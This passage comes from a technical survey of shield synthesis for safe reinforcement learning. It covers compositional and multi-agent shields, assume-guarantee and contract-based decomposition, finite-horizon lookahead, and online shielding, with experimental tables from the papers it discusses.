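Splitting by property doesn't help when a large map has only one rule, such as "never enter a trap". *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the map instead. Its agents see only part of the state, so a shield has to work with belief supports, which are the sets of states an agent could be in. The number of belief supports can grow exponentially with the size of the model, so dividing the map into smaller models is especially useful.

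One of their examples is an 8 × 8 grid with five traps. The agent starts in one of four places and chooses a direction, but with probability 0.1 it slips and may move two cells instead of one. It can tell only whether its current cell is a trap, the exit or neither. Carr and colleagues divide the grid into four quadrants and build a submodel for each:

1. The submodel contains the quadrant's own states $S_i$ and every state that the agent can reach from them in one step.
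2. States outside the quadrant form its border. They are absorbing, which means that an agent that enters one stays there, so the submodel doesn't have to represent what happens next.
3. Any unsafe state of the full model that appears in the submodel, including on its border, is also unsafe there.

A solver then computes a local shield for each submodel, and it can do this for all of them in parallel. During operation, each local shield receives the part of the belief support that lies in its own region. If the agent might be in either of two quadrants, both shields have to approve its next action. With $B_i$ for the part of the belief support in region $i$, and $\nu_i(B_i)$ for the actions that the local shield allows there, the combined shield allows

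$$\nu = \bigcap_i \nu_i(B_i).$$

Carr and colleagues prove that an agent restricted to these actions never enters an unsafe state, under two conditions. Every state of the full model must belong to at least one region, and every initial state of the full model must also be an initial state of the submodel for each region that contains it. Regions may overlap, and a submodel may have additional initial states.

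The theorem covers only the actions that the combined shield allows, and it doesn't establish that there is always at least one. In the original small tank, with safe levels 1 to 6, the combined shield can reach a state where it allows none. Suppose one submodel covers levels 0 to 3 and another covers levels 4 to 7. From level 3, opening an unlocked closed valve may lead to level 5 with the valve locked open. In the lower submodel, this is an absorbing border state at a safe level, so the lower shield allows the action. In the upper submodel, the next step from this state may overflow the tank, so the upper shield allows no action there.

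One remedy is to pass the lost state back to the lower submodel, mark it as unsafe and solve that submodel again. For the tank, a single correction produces the most permissive shield. On a larger map, a correction in one region can make states in its neighbours unsafe, so the solver may have to re-solve some regions several times.

Carr and colleagues also handle tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal. If a region doesn't contain the goal, its shield has to let the agent reach a border that leads towards the goal. Each region's initial states also include the states from which the agent can enter it, so that the local shield takes arrivals into account. This should make dead ends at the borders less likely, although the theorem doesn't rule them out.

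### How much the regions save

Carr and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of grid world. In *Obstacle*, the agent avoids traps. In *Refuel*, a rover must not run out of energy or hit an obstacle. In *Evade*, the agent escapes from a faster robot, and in *Intercept*, it has to catch one. The first number in brackets is the size of the grid. They divided *Obstacle* and *Refuel* into quadrants, and *Evade* and *Intercept* into 16 submodels, one for each combination of the agent's quadrant and the other robot's. They used the SAT-based method from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, described in the previous section, on both the whole models and the parts, with a time limit of 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours).

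| Model | States (whole) | States (submodel) | Seconds (whole) | Seconds (all parts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| Obstacle(8) | 65 | 37 | 18 | 5 |
| Obstacle(10) | 101 | 50 | 598 | 55 |
| Obstacle(16) | 257 | 101 | 6,314 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle(20) | 401 | 145 | timeout | 1,605 |
| Refuel(6,8) | 270 | 101 | 6 | 6 |
| Refuel(8,10) | 641 | 270 | 109 | 24 |
| Refuel(10,12) | 1,201 | 651 | 816 | 150 |
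| Refuel(16,18) | 4,609 | 1,235 | timeout | 860 |
| Evade(6,2) | 4,232 | 1,833 | 142 | 120 |
| Evade(8,2) | 10,368 | 2,501 | 1,510 | 213 |
| Evade(10,2) | 16,391 | 7,121 | timeout | 1,609 |
| Evade(16,2) | timeout | 14,501 | timeout | 9,601 |
| Intercept(7,1) | 4,705 | 2,501 | 116 | 32 |
| Intercept(10,1) | 9,690 | 4,705 | 1,861 | 450 |
| Intercept(16,1) | 49,235 | 10,032 | timeout | 4,601 |

With splitting, five models that had timed out as a whole became solvable. Where both versions finished, splitting usually gave a three- to elevenfold saving, but it brought little or no benefit on the smallest models, partly because of the borders between regions. The submodel sizes for *Obstacle* match a quadrant that is two cells wider and two cells taller, plus one extra state. On the 6 × 6 grid, a quadrant of 9 cells becomes a submodel with 26 states, over two thirds of the whole model. On the 20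 × 20 grid, the share is about a third.

The number of states is a poor predictor of how hard these models are to solve. *Obstacle(16)* has only 257 states but took four times as long as *Evade(8,2)*, which has 10,368. Most cells in *Obstacle* look the same to the agent, so it can rule out few of them, and the solver has to consider many more belief supports for each state.

Carr and colleagues write that their method works in environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than other model-based approaches can handle. Their table doesn't show this for the number of states. The largest model they solved whole has 10,368 states. The largest they solved in parts, among those whose full size they list, has 49,235, less than five times as many. The full size of *Evade(16,2)* is missing because that computation timed out too. If each of its 16 submodels has 14,501 states, the whole has at most about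 232,000, or about 22 times as many as the largest model solved whole. In each of the other three families, the largest model solved in parts has between about 1.6 and 5 times as many states as the largest solved whole. The claim might hold for the number of belief supports, but the table doesn't list it.

Agents with local shields or a single shield never broke the safety rule, while agents without a shield broke it 3,153 times on average during learning and 1,023 times afterwards. During learning, 75% of runs with local shields reached the goal, compared with 90% with a single shield and 25% with none. After learning, the rate was 95% with either kind of shield and 40% without one.

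All of these divisions were chosen by hand to fit the symmetry of the grids. For future work, Carr and colleagues suggest that a program could look for weakly connected parts of the transition graph and cut the model there, which would leave fewer border states and fewer places where neighbouring shields could conflict.

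## Separate shields for the agents of a multi-agent system

As with several water tanks, the number of joint states a shield must cover multiplies with each added agent. So does the number of joint actions, which are the combinations of actions that all the agents take in one step. A designer can avoid solving the joint game by computing a local shield for each agent or small group of agents. Local shields can take less computation than a centralised one, and they can allow the agents to act without communicating. Several published methods provide only one of these advantages.

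### How the joint game grows

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) extended shields from one learning agent to several in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They built a centralised shield with the standard construction by treating all the agents as one player that chooses a joint action. If the joint action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible.

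This game grows quickly as agents are added. For example, robots on a grid with 100 free cells can each stay in place or move in one of four directions. Two robots have 10,000 combinations of positions and 25 joint actions, so the solver has to consider 250,000 pairs of a state and a joint action. Four robots have 100 million combinations and 625 joint actions, which makes 62.5 billion pairs.

A coarser abstraction helps only a little. Whether two robots collide depends on their relative position, so the model can record the offset between them instead of their positions on the map. This removes one robot's position from the state, but $n$ robots still need $n-1$ offsets.

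ElSayed-Aly and colleagues used the synthesis tool Slugs to compute centralised shields for two robots on four grid maps. Each shield took less than two minutes to synthesise on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, but synthesis failed with more than two robots.

### One shield for each block of the map

Their alternative, factored shielding, divides the map into blocks and computes a shield for each block. Each shield is responsible for the agents currently in its block. In one example, two robots share a corridor of six cells, with one shield for cells 1 to 3 and another for cells 4 to 6. When a robot in cell 4 tries to move to cell 3, the system translates the move into two requests, one to leave the right-hand block and one to join the left-hand block. If the other robot is staying in cell 3, the left-hand shield rejects the request to join, and the first robot has to stay in cell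 4.

A robot can cross the border only if both shields allow it, so the right-hand shield has to keep other robots out of cell 4 until the first robot has left. This prevents a refused request from causing a collision in the block the robot tried to leave.

The amount of computation needed for a block's shield depends on the size of the block and the number of agents it may hold, but not on the size of the map. A robot is either in one of the nine cells of a 3 × 3 block or outside it, so the block's game has 100 combinations of positions for two robots and a million for six. The method therefore saves the most computation when agents rarely meet.

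With 3 × 3 blocks, two learning robots never collided on any of the four maps. They took 4 to 17% more steps to reach their targets than with a centralised shield, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues attribute partly to delays at the borders. With 5 × 5 blocks, the method also worked for four agents in a navigation task too large for a centralised shield. Shielded agents never collided over 20,000 training episodes, whereas unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one layout and 14,419 in another.

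Factored shields take less computation to synthesize, but the agents still need to communicate. Each shield needs as input the actions proposed by all the agents in its block, and neighbouring shields have to compare their decisions whenever an agent crosses from one block to another. The method also needs a default action that is always safe. A robot on a grid can stay in its cell, but a moving car may not have such an action because it can't stop instantly. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues chose the blocks by hand, using their knowledge of each problem.

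### Shields that merge when agents meet

Fixed borders can also block harmless moves. Suppose one robot is following another that is about to cross a border. The shield on the near side has no information about whether the front robot will be allowed across, so it stops the robot behind from moving forward.

Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use shields without fixed borders. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next $k$ steps. At every step, the program groups agents that are close together and computes one joint shield for each group. When the agents move apart, it splits the joint shield. It also computes a new shield when an agent tries to leave the area its current shield covers.

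In grid worlds with four robots, factored and merging shields both prevented all collisions, but the robots needed fewer steps with merging shields. Xiao and colleagues also tested agents in an unbounded continuous space, where the agents have momentum and need more distance to brake at higher speeds. Factored shields can't cover such a space in advance. With merging shields, groups of 4, 8 and 12 agents had no collisions in these tests. Groups of 12 agents trained with a collision penalty instead of a shield averaged between 26 and 44 collisions, depending on the task and the learning algorithm.

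Each game covers only agents that are close together, so these results don't mean that the solver handled a joint game with 12 agents. If all the agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a centralised one and the exponential growth returns, just when collisions are most likely. The program computes shields while the agents are moving, so its speed matters, but Xiao and colleagues did not analyse its running time.

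The guarantee is also weaker than that of an ordinary shield, because a shield that looks only $k$ steps ahead may allow an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. In another experiment, the program had to learn the environment's dynamics from data, and the agents could no longer brake. The safety rate stayed above 90% with four and eight agents, but the shields no longer prevented every collision.

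### Splitting a finished centralised shield

Agents that can't communicate need shields that work independently during operation. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) presents a way to turn a centralised shield into such local shields. According to the paper, a centralised shield requires communication because whether one agent's action is safe may depend on what the others do in the same step, and because the shield's next internal state may depend on actions that some agents can't observe.

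Therefore, every combination of actions the local shields allow must be safe, and each agent must be able to work out the next shield state from its next observation. Melcer and colleagues call these conditions "Cartesian" and "unambiguous".

The first condition can rule out safe behaviour. Suppose two half-full tanks share a pump that can feed only one open valve at a time. Of the four joint actions, only opening both valves is unsafe. Independent local shields cannot allow exactly the other three, because if each agent may open its valve, both may do so at once.

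For each state of the centralised shield and each possible observation, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It picks any safe joint action, such as closing both valves.
2. It tries to add another action for one agent, such as opening the first valve. This creates new combinations with all the actions that the other agents may already take.
3. It keeps the new action if all these combinations are safe and the next shield state is still clear from the next observation. Here, the only new combination is an open first valve and a closed second valve, which is safe.
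4. It does the same for every remaining action. Allowing the second valve to open would make it possible to open both, so the algorithm rejects this.

The first agent now has priority, and the second has to keep its valve closed. If the algorithm had considered the second agent first, the roles would be reversed.

Melcer and colleagues tested the method on two robots with five actions each. Slugs took about five minutes to compute the centralised shield, which had 71,130 states before they removed duplicate and unreachable ones. Splitting it into local shields took less than 30 seconds. On average, the centralised shield allowed 23.30 of the 25 joint actions per state, and the local shields allowed 22.07. For two particles with momentum, the centralised shield initially had 170,348 states and allowed an average of 21.67 joint actions per state, compared with 20.81 for the local shields. Agents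 with local shields never broke the safety rules and generally earned about as much reward as agents with a centralised shield.

The averages understate how many actions splitting removes in the states that matter most, where the robots are close together. Robots that are far apart can't collide, so splitting removes few of their actions.

Splitting a centralised shield lets the agents use it without communicating, but the centralised shield must still be synthesised first, and its size tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents. The splitting step itself takes time proportional to the number of pairs of a shield state and an observation. Melcer and colleagues split a centralised shield because finding local shields directly is generally hard and may even be undecidable, in which case no algorithm could solve every case.

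Even with two agents, Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their abstractions with subtle but serious bugs before they had accurate ones. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis) proposes learning the shield instead for environments without a model or a safety specification.

### When agents see different things

The 2022 method works only if all agents have the same information about safety. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) drops this requirement. A local shield must then allow the same actions in all states that its agent can't tell apart, so a good way of splitting the actions in one state may conflict with a good way of splitting them in another.

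In an example from Melcer and colleagues, two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, but only the first agent can tell the states apart. Splitting the shield works if the split fixes the second agent's action and lets the first adapt. Fixing the first agent's action instead leaves no working shield, because the second would have to adapt to a state it can't recognise. The number of ways to combine such choices grows exponentially with the number of states, so Melcer and colleagues use a SAT solver to search for a combination that leaves every agent at least one action for every observation.

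This version found local shields for a grid world in which agents need a flashlight to see each other from a distance. The 2022 method and a simpler version without the SAT solver both failed there. On a 6 × 6 grid with the slowest-charging flashlight, the average return was about −24 with local shields, 30 with local shields that also used the previous step, and 77 with a centralised shield. But on a 10 × 10 grid, the local shields that used the previous step did better than the centralised shield.

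The SAT-based method also begins with a centralised shield, and it sometimes reports failure even when suitable local shields exist. Melcer and colleagues suggest using symbolic methods to handle larger models.

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives local shields a longer memory. The designer describes the safe behaviour of the whole system in a small formal language. A program compiles this description into a global shield and then derives a local shield for each agent. Each local shield tracks which states of the global shield its agent can't yet rule out. Even agents that see nothing can then avoid each other by following a prearranged sequence of moves. However, if the global shield has $m$ states, a local shield may have to distinguish between up to $2^m$ sets of them, and each state may already contain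 a set of environment states.

Yang and Yoshida tested two and three agents on grids of up to 5 × 5 cells. In tests with random movements, no shielded agents collided, but the local shields sometimes had no action left that was certain to be safe. With three agents on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, this happened in 41% of runs when the agents had a viewing radius of one cell, and in 2% when the radius was two. A more cautious specification prevented these failures, mostly by keeping the agents where they were. All three agents then reached their targets in less than 1% of runs.

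### Local shields with ordered guarantees

To reduce the computation needed for synthesis as well, a method has to avoid building the joint game. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) computes each local shield from a projection, a smaller model with only the variables that one agent observes. The shields need no communication during operation.

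Their main example is a platoon of cars with adaptive cruise control. Car 1 is at the back, and the environment controls the car at the front. Once a second, each of the other cars chooses to accelerate, brake or keep its speed, which changes the speed by 2, −2 or 0 metres per second. Speeds range from −10 to 20 metres per second, so the cars can reverse. Car $i$ observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

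Computing a separate shield for each car to keep the gap in front of it safe works only for car 1. Any other car might be hit from behind, which stops both cars and leaves them unable to respond. The car in front could then reverse into the damaged car. No action can rule this out, so no local shield exists for these cars. Letting a car observe the gap behind it wouldn't help, since it still couldn't control the car there.

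Human drivers deal with this by trusting the driver behind them to keep a safe distance. Similarly, when Brorholt and colleagues compute the shield for car $i$, they assume that the shield of car $i-1$ prevents a crash from behind. This is an example of assume-guarantee reasoning, which was originally used to verify programs with several components. In the classical rule, the components form a chain. The first must guarantee some property without assuming anything, and each of the others may assume the guarantee of the one before it. If every component meets its guarantee under its assumption, and the last guarantee is the safety property of the whole program, then the program is safe.

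For shields, the designer puts the agents in order and gives each agent $i$ a safety property $\phi_i$. All these properties together must imply the safety property of the whole system. Let $M$ be the model of the whole system, and let $M_{<i}$ be the same model without the transitions that the most permissive shield for $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_{i-1}$ blocks. A bar with the index $i$ marks a projection to the variables of agent $i$. The rule for local shields $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ is then

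$$\frac{M_{<i}|_i \text{ under } \sigma_i \text{ always stays in } \phi_i|_i \quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n}{M \text{ under } \sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n \text{ together always stays in } \phi_1\cap\dots\cap\phi_n}$$

The rule also requires that the local shields always leave at least one joint action. They do so whenever each agent has an allowed action and every combination of these actions is possible in the model, because each shield restricts a different agent. Finally, the projected property $\phi_i|_i$ must count an observation as safe only if every state of the whole system that matches it is safe. If each agent in the pump example saw only its own valve, an open valve would count as unsafe, since the other valve might be open too.

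The proof is by induction on the order of the agents. The first shield enforces $\phi_1$ without any assumption. If the first $i-1$ shields enforce their properties, they can't allow any transition that $M_{<i}$ lacks, because the most permissive shield allows everything that a correct shield may allow. Any property that shield $i$ enforces in $M_{<i}$ therefore also holds when the first $i-1$ shields are in place. Without an order, two agents could each rely on the other's guarantee even though neither could keep its own.

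Taken literally, the rule requires a shield for the whole system to construct $M_{<i}$, which would defeat its purpose. In the platoon, however, the effect of the guarantees on car $i$ is easy to see, because they remove crashes from behind. The solver therefore only needs a model with three variables.

The table shows how much this saves. The state counts are rough estimates based on speeds in steps of 2 metres per second and gaps in whole metres.

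| Shield | Largest gap | Variables | States (estimate) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One car, local | 50 m | 3 | 13,000 | 3 seconds |
| One car, local | 200 m | 3 | 51,000 | 6.5 seconds |
| Three cars, centralised | 50 m | 5 | 10 million | 78 minutes |
| Three cars, centralised | 200 m | 5 | 160 million | stopped after 12 hours |
| Ten cars, centralised | 200 m | 19 | about $6\times10^{32}$ | not attempted |

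When Brorholt and colleagues stopped the centralised computation for three cars, it was less than 3% complete. At that rate, it would have taken more than 16 days. With the smaller gap, the centralised shield took about 1,500 times as long to compute as the local one. All the controlled cars follow the same rules, so one local shield, computed in 6.5 seconds, served all nine of them in a platoon of ten.

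A BDD-based solver might reduce the difference for three cars, because the platoon's rules mostly add and compare numbers, which suits BDDs under a good variable order. Brorholt and colleagues report no comparison with BDD-based synthesis. The local shield would still have the advantage that the computation it needs does not grow with the number of cars.

A centralised shield could allow more behaviour than local shields because it can coordinate the cars. The experiments don't measure how much more, because a centralised shield for the full platoon was infeasible to compute. They show that the cars can learn to drive reasonably well under local shields. The cars were meant to minimise the sum of all the gaps over 100 seconds. This sum averaged 71,871 for cars that chose randomly among the allowed actions, and the best learned behaviour reduced it to 26,435. The best unshielded cars reached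 16,854, but they did so by driving very close together and risking a crash.

### The chemical plant

Brorholt and colleagues also applied the rule to a network in which one agent can affect several others. Ten production units, each with its own tank, pass material to one another and to two consumers. Each agent sees only the volume in its tank and a shared timer. Every half second, it opens or closes each of its three inflows, but it can't stop material from flowing out. Each agent therefore has eight possible settings, and ten agents have about a billion joint actions. Brorholt and colleagues give nine settings per agent, which would make about 3.5 billion. All tanks must stay below 50 litres, and units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must never run empty.

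Unit 9 can't guarantee its own supply, because its only outside provider delivers too little to meet the highest possible demand. It also needs material from other units, so Brorholt and colleagues require that none of the ten units ever run empty. Units 1 to 3 can guarantee their own part of this without assumptions, units 4 and 5 rely on units 1 to 3, and so on through the network.

The units differ only in whether they have one outflow or two, so two local shields are enough for the whole plant. Computing them took less than a second. The drawback is a stricter rule for units 1 to 8, which the original safety property would have allowed to run empty.

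Brorholt and colleagues wrote the guarantees and their order by hand for both examples. They call finding suitable guarantees "an art" and leave automating it to future work. Because the guarantees are ordered, the rule doesn't apply when two agents each need a guarantee from the other before they can give their own.

### Contracts between agents that rely on each other

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) allows such circular dependencies. Its first example has the same structure as the two tanks with a shared pump. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. Only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe, and (1, 0) earns the highest reward.

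If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must choose 0, which rules out the team's best safe joint action. But if agent 2 commits to choosing 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1. The splitting algorithm of Melcer and colleagues could also produce this result, but only if it happened to give agent 1 priority.

A contract consists of one commitment per agent, written in temporal logic, and all the commitments together must imply the global safety property. Each agent's shield may rely on the commitments of all the others. To make sure that the agents can really keep them all at once, a program checks the whole contract in a single game:

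1. It translates each commitment into a specification automaton.
2. It builds a product game in which each state combines the state $s$ of the whole system with one state of every automaton. With $S$ for the set of system states and $Q_i$ for the states of automaton $i$, there are up to $|S|\cdot|Q_1|\cdots|Q_n|$ combinations.
3. It computes the states from which the agents can keep all their commitments forever while choosing their actions independently.
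4. It accepts the contract if the initial state is among them.

The third step uses rectangles of actions. A rectangle $R_1\times\dots\times R_n$ contains every joint action that results when each agent $i$ picks freely from its own non-empty list $R_i$. Let $W_0$ contain all states of the product game, and let $\mathrm{Post}(x,a)$ be the possible successors of state $x$ after joint action $a$. In each round, the program computes

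$$W_{k+1}=\{\,x : \text{no commitment is broken in } x \text{ and } \exists R\ \forall a\in R\ \ \mathrm{Post}(x,a)\subseteq W_k\,\},$$

where $R$ ranges over rectangles of legal actions. When the set stops changing, the program picks a rectangle for each remaining state, preferring those with longer lists. The list $R_i$ then contains the actions that agent $i$'s local shield allows in that state.

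A single joint action is also a rectangle, with one entry in each list. A state therefore has a suitable rectangle exactly when it has a suitable joint action, and the fixed point is the same as in an ordinary safety game with a central controller. The rectangles only affect which actions the agents may take in the remaining states. The contract method removes communication during operation but does not shrink the game, which combines the states of the whole system with those of several automata.

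The local shields work without communication only if each agent can also determine its current list from the contract and its own observations, even though the list depends on a state of the product game.

One experiment shows why contracts can be worth this effort. In a grid world called Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. Until someone reaches the goal, the runner must always have a way back. If the shields are independent, the agents on the plates might leave at any time, so the runner's shield can't let it through the doors. Under the contract, these two agents commit to staying on their plates, so the runner can cross safely.

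A program searches for the contracts by trying many combinations of short formulas, but designers still have to supply the vocabulary, which includes statements such as "this agent keeps the other agent's reserved route clear". The table shows the size of each model and the results of the search.

| Environment | Controlled agents | Model | Contracts considered | Contracts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
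| Car Platoon | 2 | 3 cars, speeds 0 to 2, gaps below 20 | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector (route planning) | 2 | 5 × 5 grid | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland (trains) | 2 | 7 × 3 grid, single track | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | 5 × 5 grid, one food item | 4,097 | 390 |
| RWARE (warehouse) | 2 | 3 shelf columns of height 8 | 1,369 | 16 |
| Pressure Plate | 3 | 7 × 4 grid | 2 | 1 |

In every environment except the warehouse, the number of contracts considered was one more than a preset limit, so the search probably stopped before trying all combinations. There were also fewer useful alternatives than accepted contracts. No environment had more than two retained contracts with commitments stricter than the global safety property, and the warehouse had none.

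During training, a selection algorithm switches between the accepted contracts and increasingly favours those that earn more reward. In the environments where ordinary independent shields also worked, the agents earned more reward than with those shields and came close to the reward of a learner with a centralised shield and central control. Contracts can also enforce the chosen safety property in Connector, Pressure Plate and the warehouse, where independent shields can't.

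However, all six models are small. Car Platoon has roughly 10,000 combinations of speeds and safe gaps, compared with about 160 million for the three-car platoon of Brorholt and colleagues. Adalat and colleagues give training times of about 30 to 75 minutes, but these exclude the search for contracts, whose duration they don't report. For the larger platoon, their method would have to solve a game that includes the platoon's global state space. The centralised computation on that same state space was less than 3% complete after 12 hours.

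## Limited lookahead and shields computed during operation

Most of the methods so far compute a shield for every state before the agent starts, including states it will never visit. A program can instead wait until the agent reaches a state, work out what could happen in the next few steps, and block any action after which the agent might not be able to stay safe for that long. The amount of computation then depends on how much can happen in those steps and hardly at all on the size of the full game. But the shield may allow an action that causes harm only after those steps.

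### How far ahead is far enough

Suppose the small tank, with safe levels 1 to 6, is at level 3 and its valve is closed and unlocked. If the agent opens it, the level will be 3, 4 or 5 one step later. All three are safe, so a shield with a horizon of one step allows the action. A shield with a horizon of two steps also checks the next step. The valve will still be locked open then, so the level may rise from 5 to 7, and this shield blocks the action.

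The sets from the fixed-point computation describe this exactly. $W_j$ contains the states from which the agent can stay safe for at least $j$ more steps, so a shield with horizon $h$ allows the actions

$$A_h(s)=\{\,a : \delta(s,a,e)\in W_{h-1}\text{ for every } e\,\}.$$

If the backward computation stops changing after $k$ rounds, $W_k$ is the winning region. A horizon of $k+1$, which checks each successor $k$ steps ahead, then gives the same shield as solving the full game. The small tank's computation stops changing after one round, so a horizon of two is enough. With a horizon of one, the shield allows 27 state-action pairs in the 21 winning states, while the full-game shield allows 24. The three pairs it wrongly allows are opening the valve at level 3, opening it at level 4, and closing it at level 2.

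A horizon of $k+1$ is always sufficient, but a shorter horizon $h$ gives the same result if every action from a winning state whose possible successors all lie in $W_{h-1}$ also keeps them all in the winning region. If the horizon is too short, the shield allows some actions that the full solution would block. It never blocks an action that the full solution would allow, because every $W_j$ contains the winning region.

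Finding $k$ is difficult because it usually means solving the full game, but designers can sometimes derive a limit from the system itself. In the larger hot-water tank, the agent can correct a valve setting after three seconds, so a horizon of three is exact. A car needs a horizon about as long as its braking time. But in the earlier example of an $n$-bit timer that causes an error at zero, a shield would need a horizon of about $2^n$ steps to recognise that every state is lost.

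If each step allows $b$ combinations of an action and an environment move, there are up to $b^h$ sequences of $h$ steps. Many sequences lead to the same state, and a program that stores its results needs to handle each pair of a state and a number of remaining steps only once. For the small tank, ten steps give up to $5^{10}$ sequences, or about 10 million, but only 320 such pairs.

Lookahead is most useful when the full game has far more states than can be reached in the next few steps. For example, four independent hot-water tanks have about 130 billion joint states. If all four valves are closed and free to move, there are about 18 million possible sequences of three steps, which end in only about 230,000 different joint states. Checking these gives the same answer for the current state as solving the whole game.

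### Risk within a fixed number of steps

In a Markov decision process, a shield can measure how likely an action is to cause harm within the horizon. With $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability of reaching $s'$, the risk of action $a$ is

$$r_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} r_{h-1}(s',a'),$$

where an unsafe successor counts as a risk of 1, and a safe successor with no steps left counts as 0. The minimum means that the agent is assumed to act as safely as possible from then on. Pranger and Könighofer use this definition in Tempest, where the user writes the horizon into the safety property.

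Suppose an open valve in the small tank raises the level by 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. Opening the valve at level 3 has a one-step risk of zero. The two-step risk is 1/9, because the level must rise by 2 in both steps to overflow. The risk stays at 1/9 for longer horizons, since the agent can close the valve after the second step.

Jansen and colleagues give two reasons for using a finite horizon besides reducing computation. Over an infinite horizon, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, so it doesn't help in choosing between actions. They also learn their model of the other agents from observations, and its errors accumulate over time.

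Their shield compares each action with the safest one available. For a parameter $\delta$ between 0 and 1, it allows action $a$ if $\delta\, r_h(s,a)\le \min_{a'} r_h(s,a')$. With $\delta=0.5$, the agent may take up to twice the lowest available risk. In the tank example, keeping the valve closed has no risk, so the shield blocks opening it for any positive $\delta$. But if the safest action in some state had a risk of 40%, a shield with $\delta=0.5$ would also allow one with a risk of 80%. This rule always allows at least one action, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on the risk.

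In Pac-Man, Jansen and colleagues left out the dots, computed the shield for one decision at a time and treated the ghosts separately, as described earlier. They also left out any ghost too far away to reach Pac-Man within the ten-step horizon, then combined the risks from the others. If two ghosts have independent risks of 10% and 20%, the combined risk is 28%.

Computing the probabilities for the largest maze took about five and a half hours on a single processor core, or roughly 0.07 seconds per run of the model checker, the program that calculates them. During operation, the shield only had to look up the results. The table shows how often Pac-Man won during 300 training games.

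| Maze | Ghosts | Model-checking runs | Time (seconds) | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 584 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 1,072 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 3,681 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 19,941 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the average score in every maze, but it hardly helped Pac-Man win against three or four ghosts. Jansen and colleagues explain that a shield with a ten-step horizon could not keep the ghosts from encircling Pac-Man.

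Treating the ghosts separately may have contributed to this. Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor with a ghost approaching from each end. It could escape either ghost alone by running away from it, so the risk computed for each ghost may be low. The combined risk is then also low, although Pac-Man has no way out. The risks are independent for a fixed route, but here each is computed for a different route.

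Another way to save work is to shield only the places where accidents are likely. In a warehouse with several forklifts, most of the danger was near the shared exit. Shielding the two crossings closest to the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 31%, and shielding eight raised it to 71%. Shielding more than eight made little difference.

### Computing the shield while the agent moves

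*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) moves this computation from the preparation phase into operation. It relies on the time between decisions, since many agents don't have to make one at every step. A robot in a corridor, for example, only has to choose a direction at the next crossing, so a program can compute the shield before the robot gets there.

The extended version, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tests the idea on a two-player game of Snake in a maze. Each time the agent's snake enters a corridor, the program does the following:

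1. It works out where the other snake could be when the agent reaches the next crossing, and how likely each position is.
2. It extends the model by a further $h$ turns for both snakes.
3. It computes the lowest achievable collision risk for each way out of the crossing.
4. When the agent arrives, it blocks the ways out that are too risky.

The risk in the third step is an average over the other snake's possible positions. If the other snake chooses a direction in the meantime, the program can recompute the risk with this information. It can reuse much of its earlier work because the probabilities in the model haven't changed.

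With a horizon of up to 17 steps, all 200 measured computations took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was below one second, but the slowest computation took about three seconds. Horizons close to 30 took more than ten seconds on average and sometimes minutes. Snakes of length 15 took only slightly longer than snakes of length 10, although the full game grows exponentially with the snake's length.

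With a horizon of 15, a simple learning agent never lost through a collision during training. It then won 96 of 100 games with the shield on, while an agent trained and tested without a shield won 54.

These agents also needed the shield after training. In a later experiment with neural networks, an agent trained with a shield won 906 of 1,000 games with the shield on and 698 without it. An agent trained without a shield won 870 games on its own, apparently because it had learned from its crashes. Penalising the shielded agents for each blocked action raised their wins without the shield to only 741 to 776.

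The method gives no upper limit on computing time, so the agent must be able to wait safely if it reaches a crossing before the result is ready. This is reasonable for many warehouse robots but not for a car approaching a junction at speed. The method is also unsuitable if the agent has to decide at every step, because there is no time to compute between decisions and the number of possible futures grows too quickly.

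### Using an emulator as the model

Both of these methods need a written model of the environment. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig et al., 2021) instead uses the Atari emulator, the program that runs the games. Before each action, the shield runs the game ahead for $H$ steps, checks for unsafe states and returns to the current state. It then chooses the agent's highest-ranked action among those that begin at least one safe sequence of $H$ steps.

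One safe sequence is enough because the emulator is deterministic once the game has started, so the same actions always have the same result. The search therefore only has to find one safe sequence of agent actions, without checking it against different possible responses from the environment. If the emulator sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, as many training set-ups do, a single safe sequence would not be enough.

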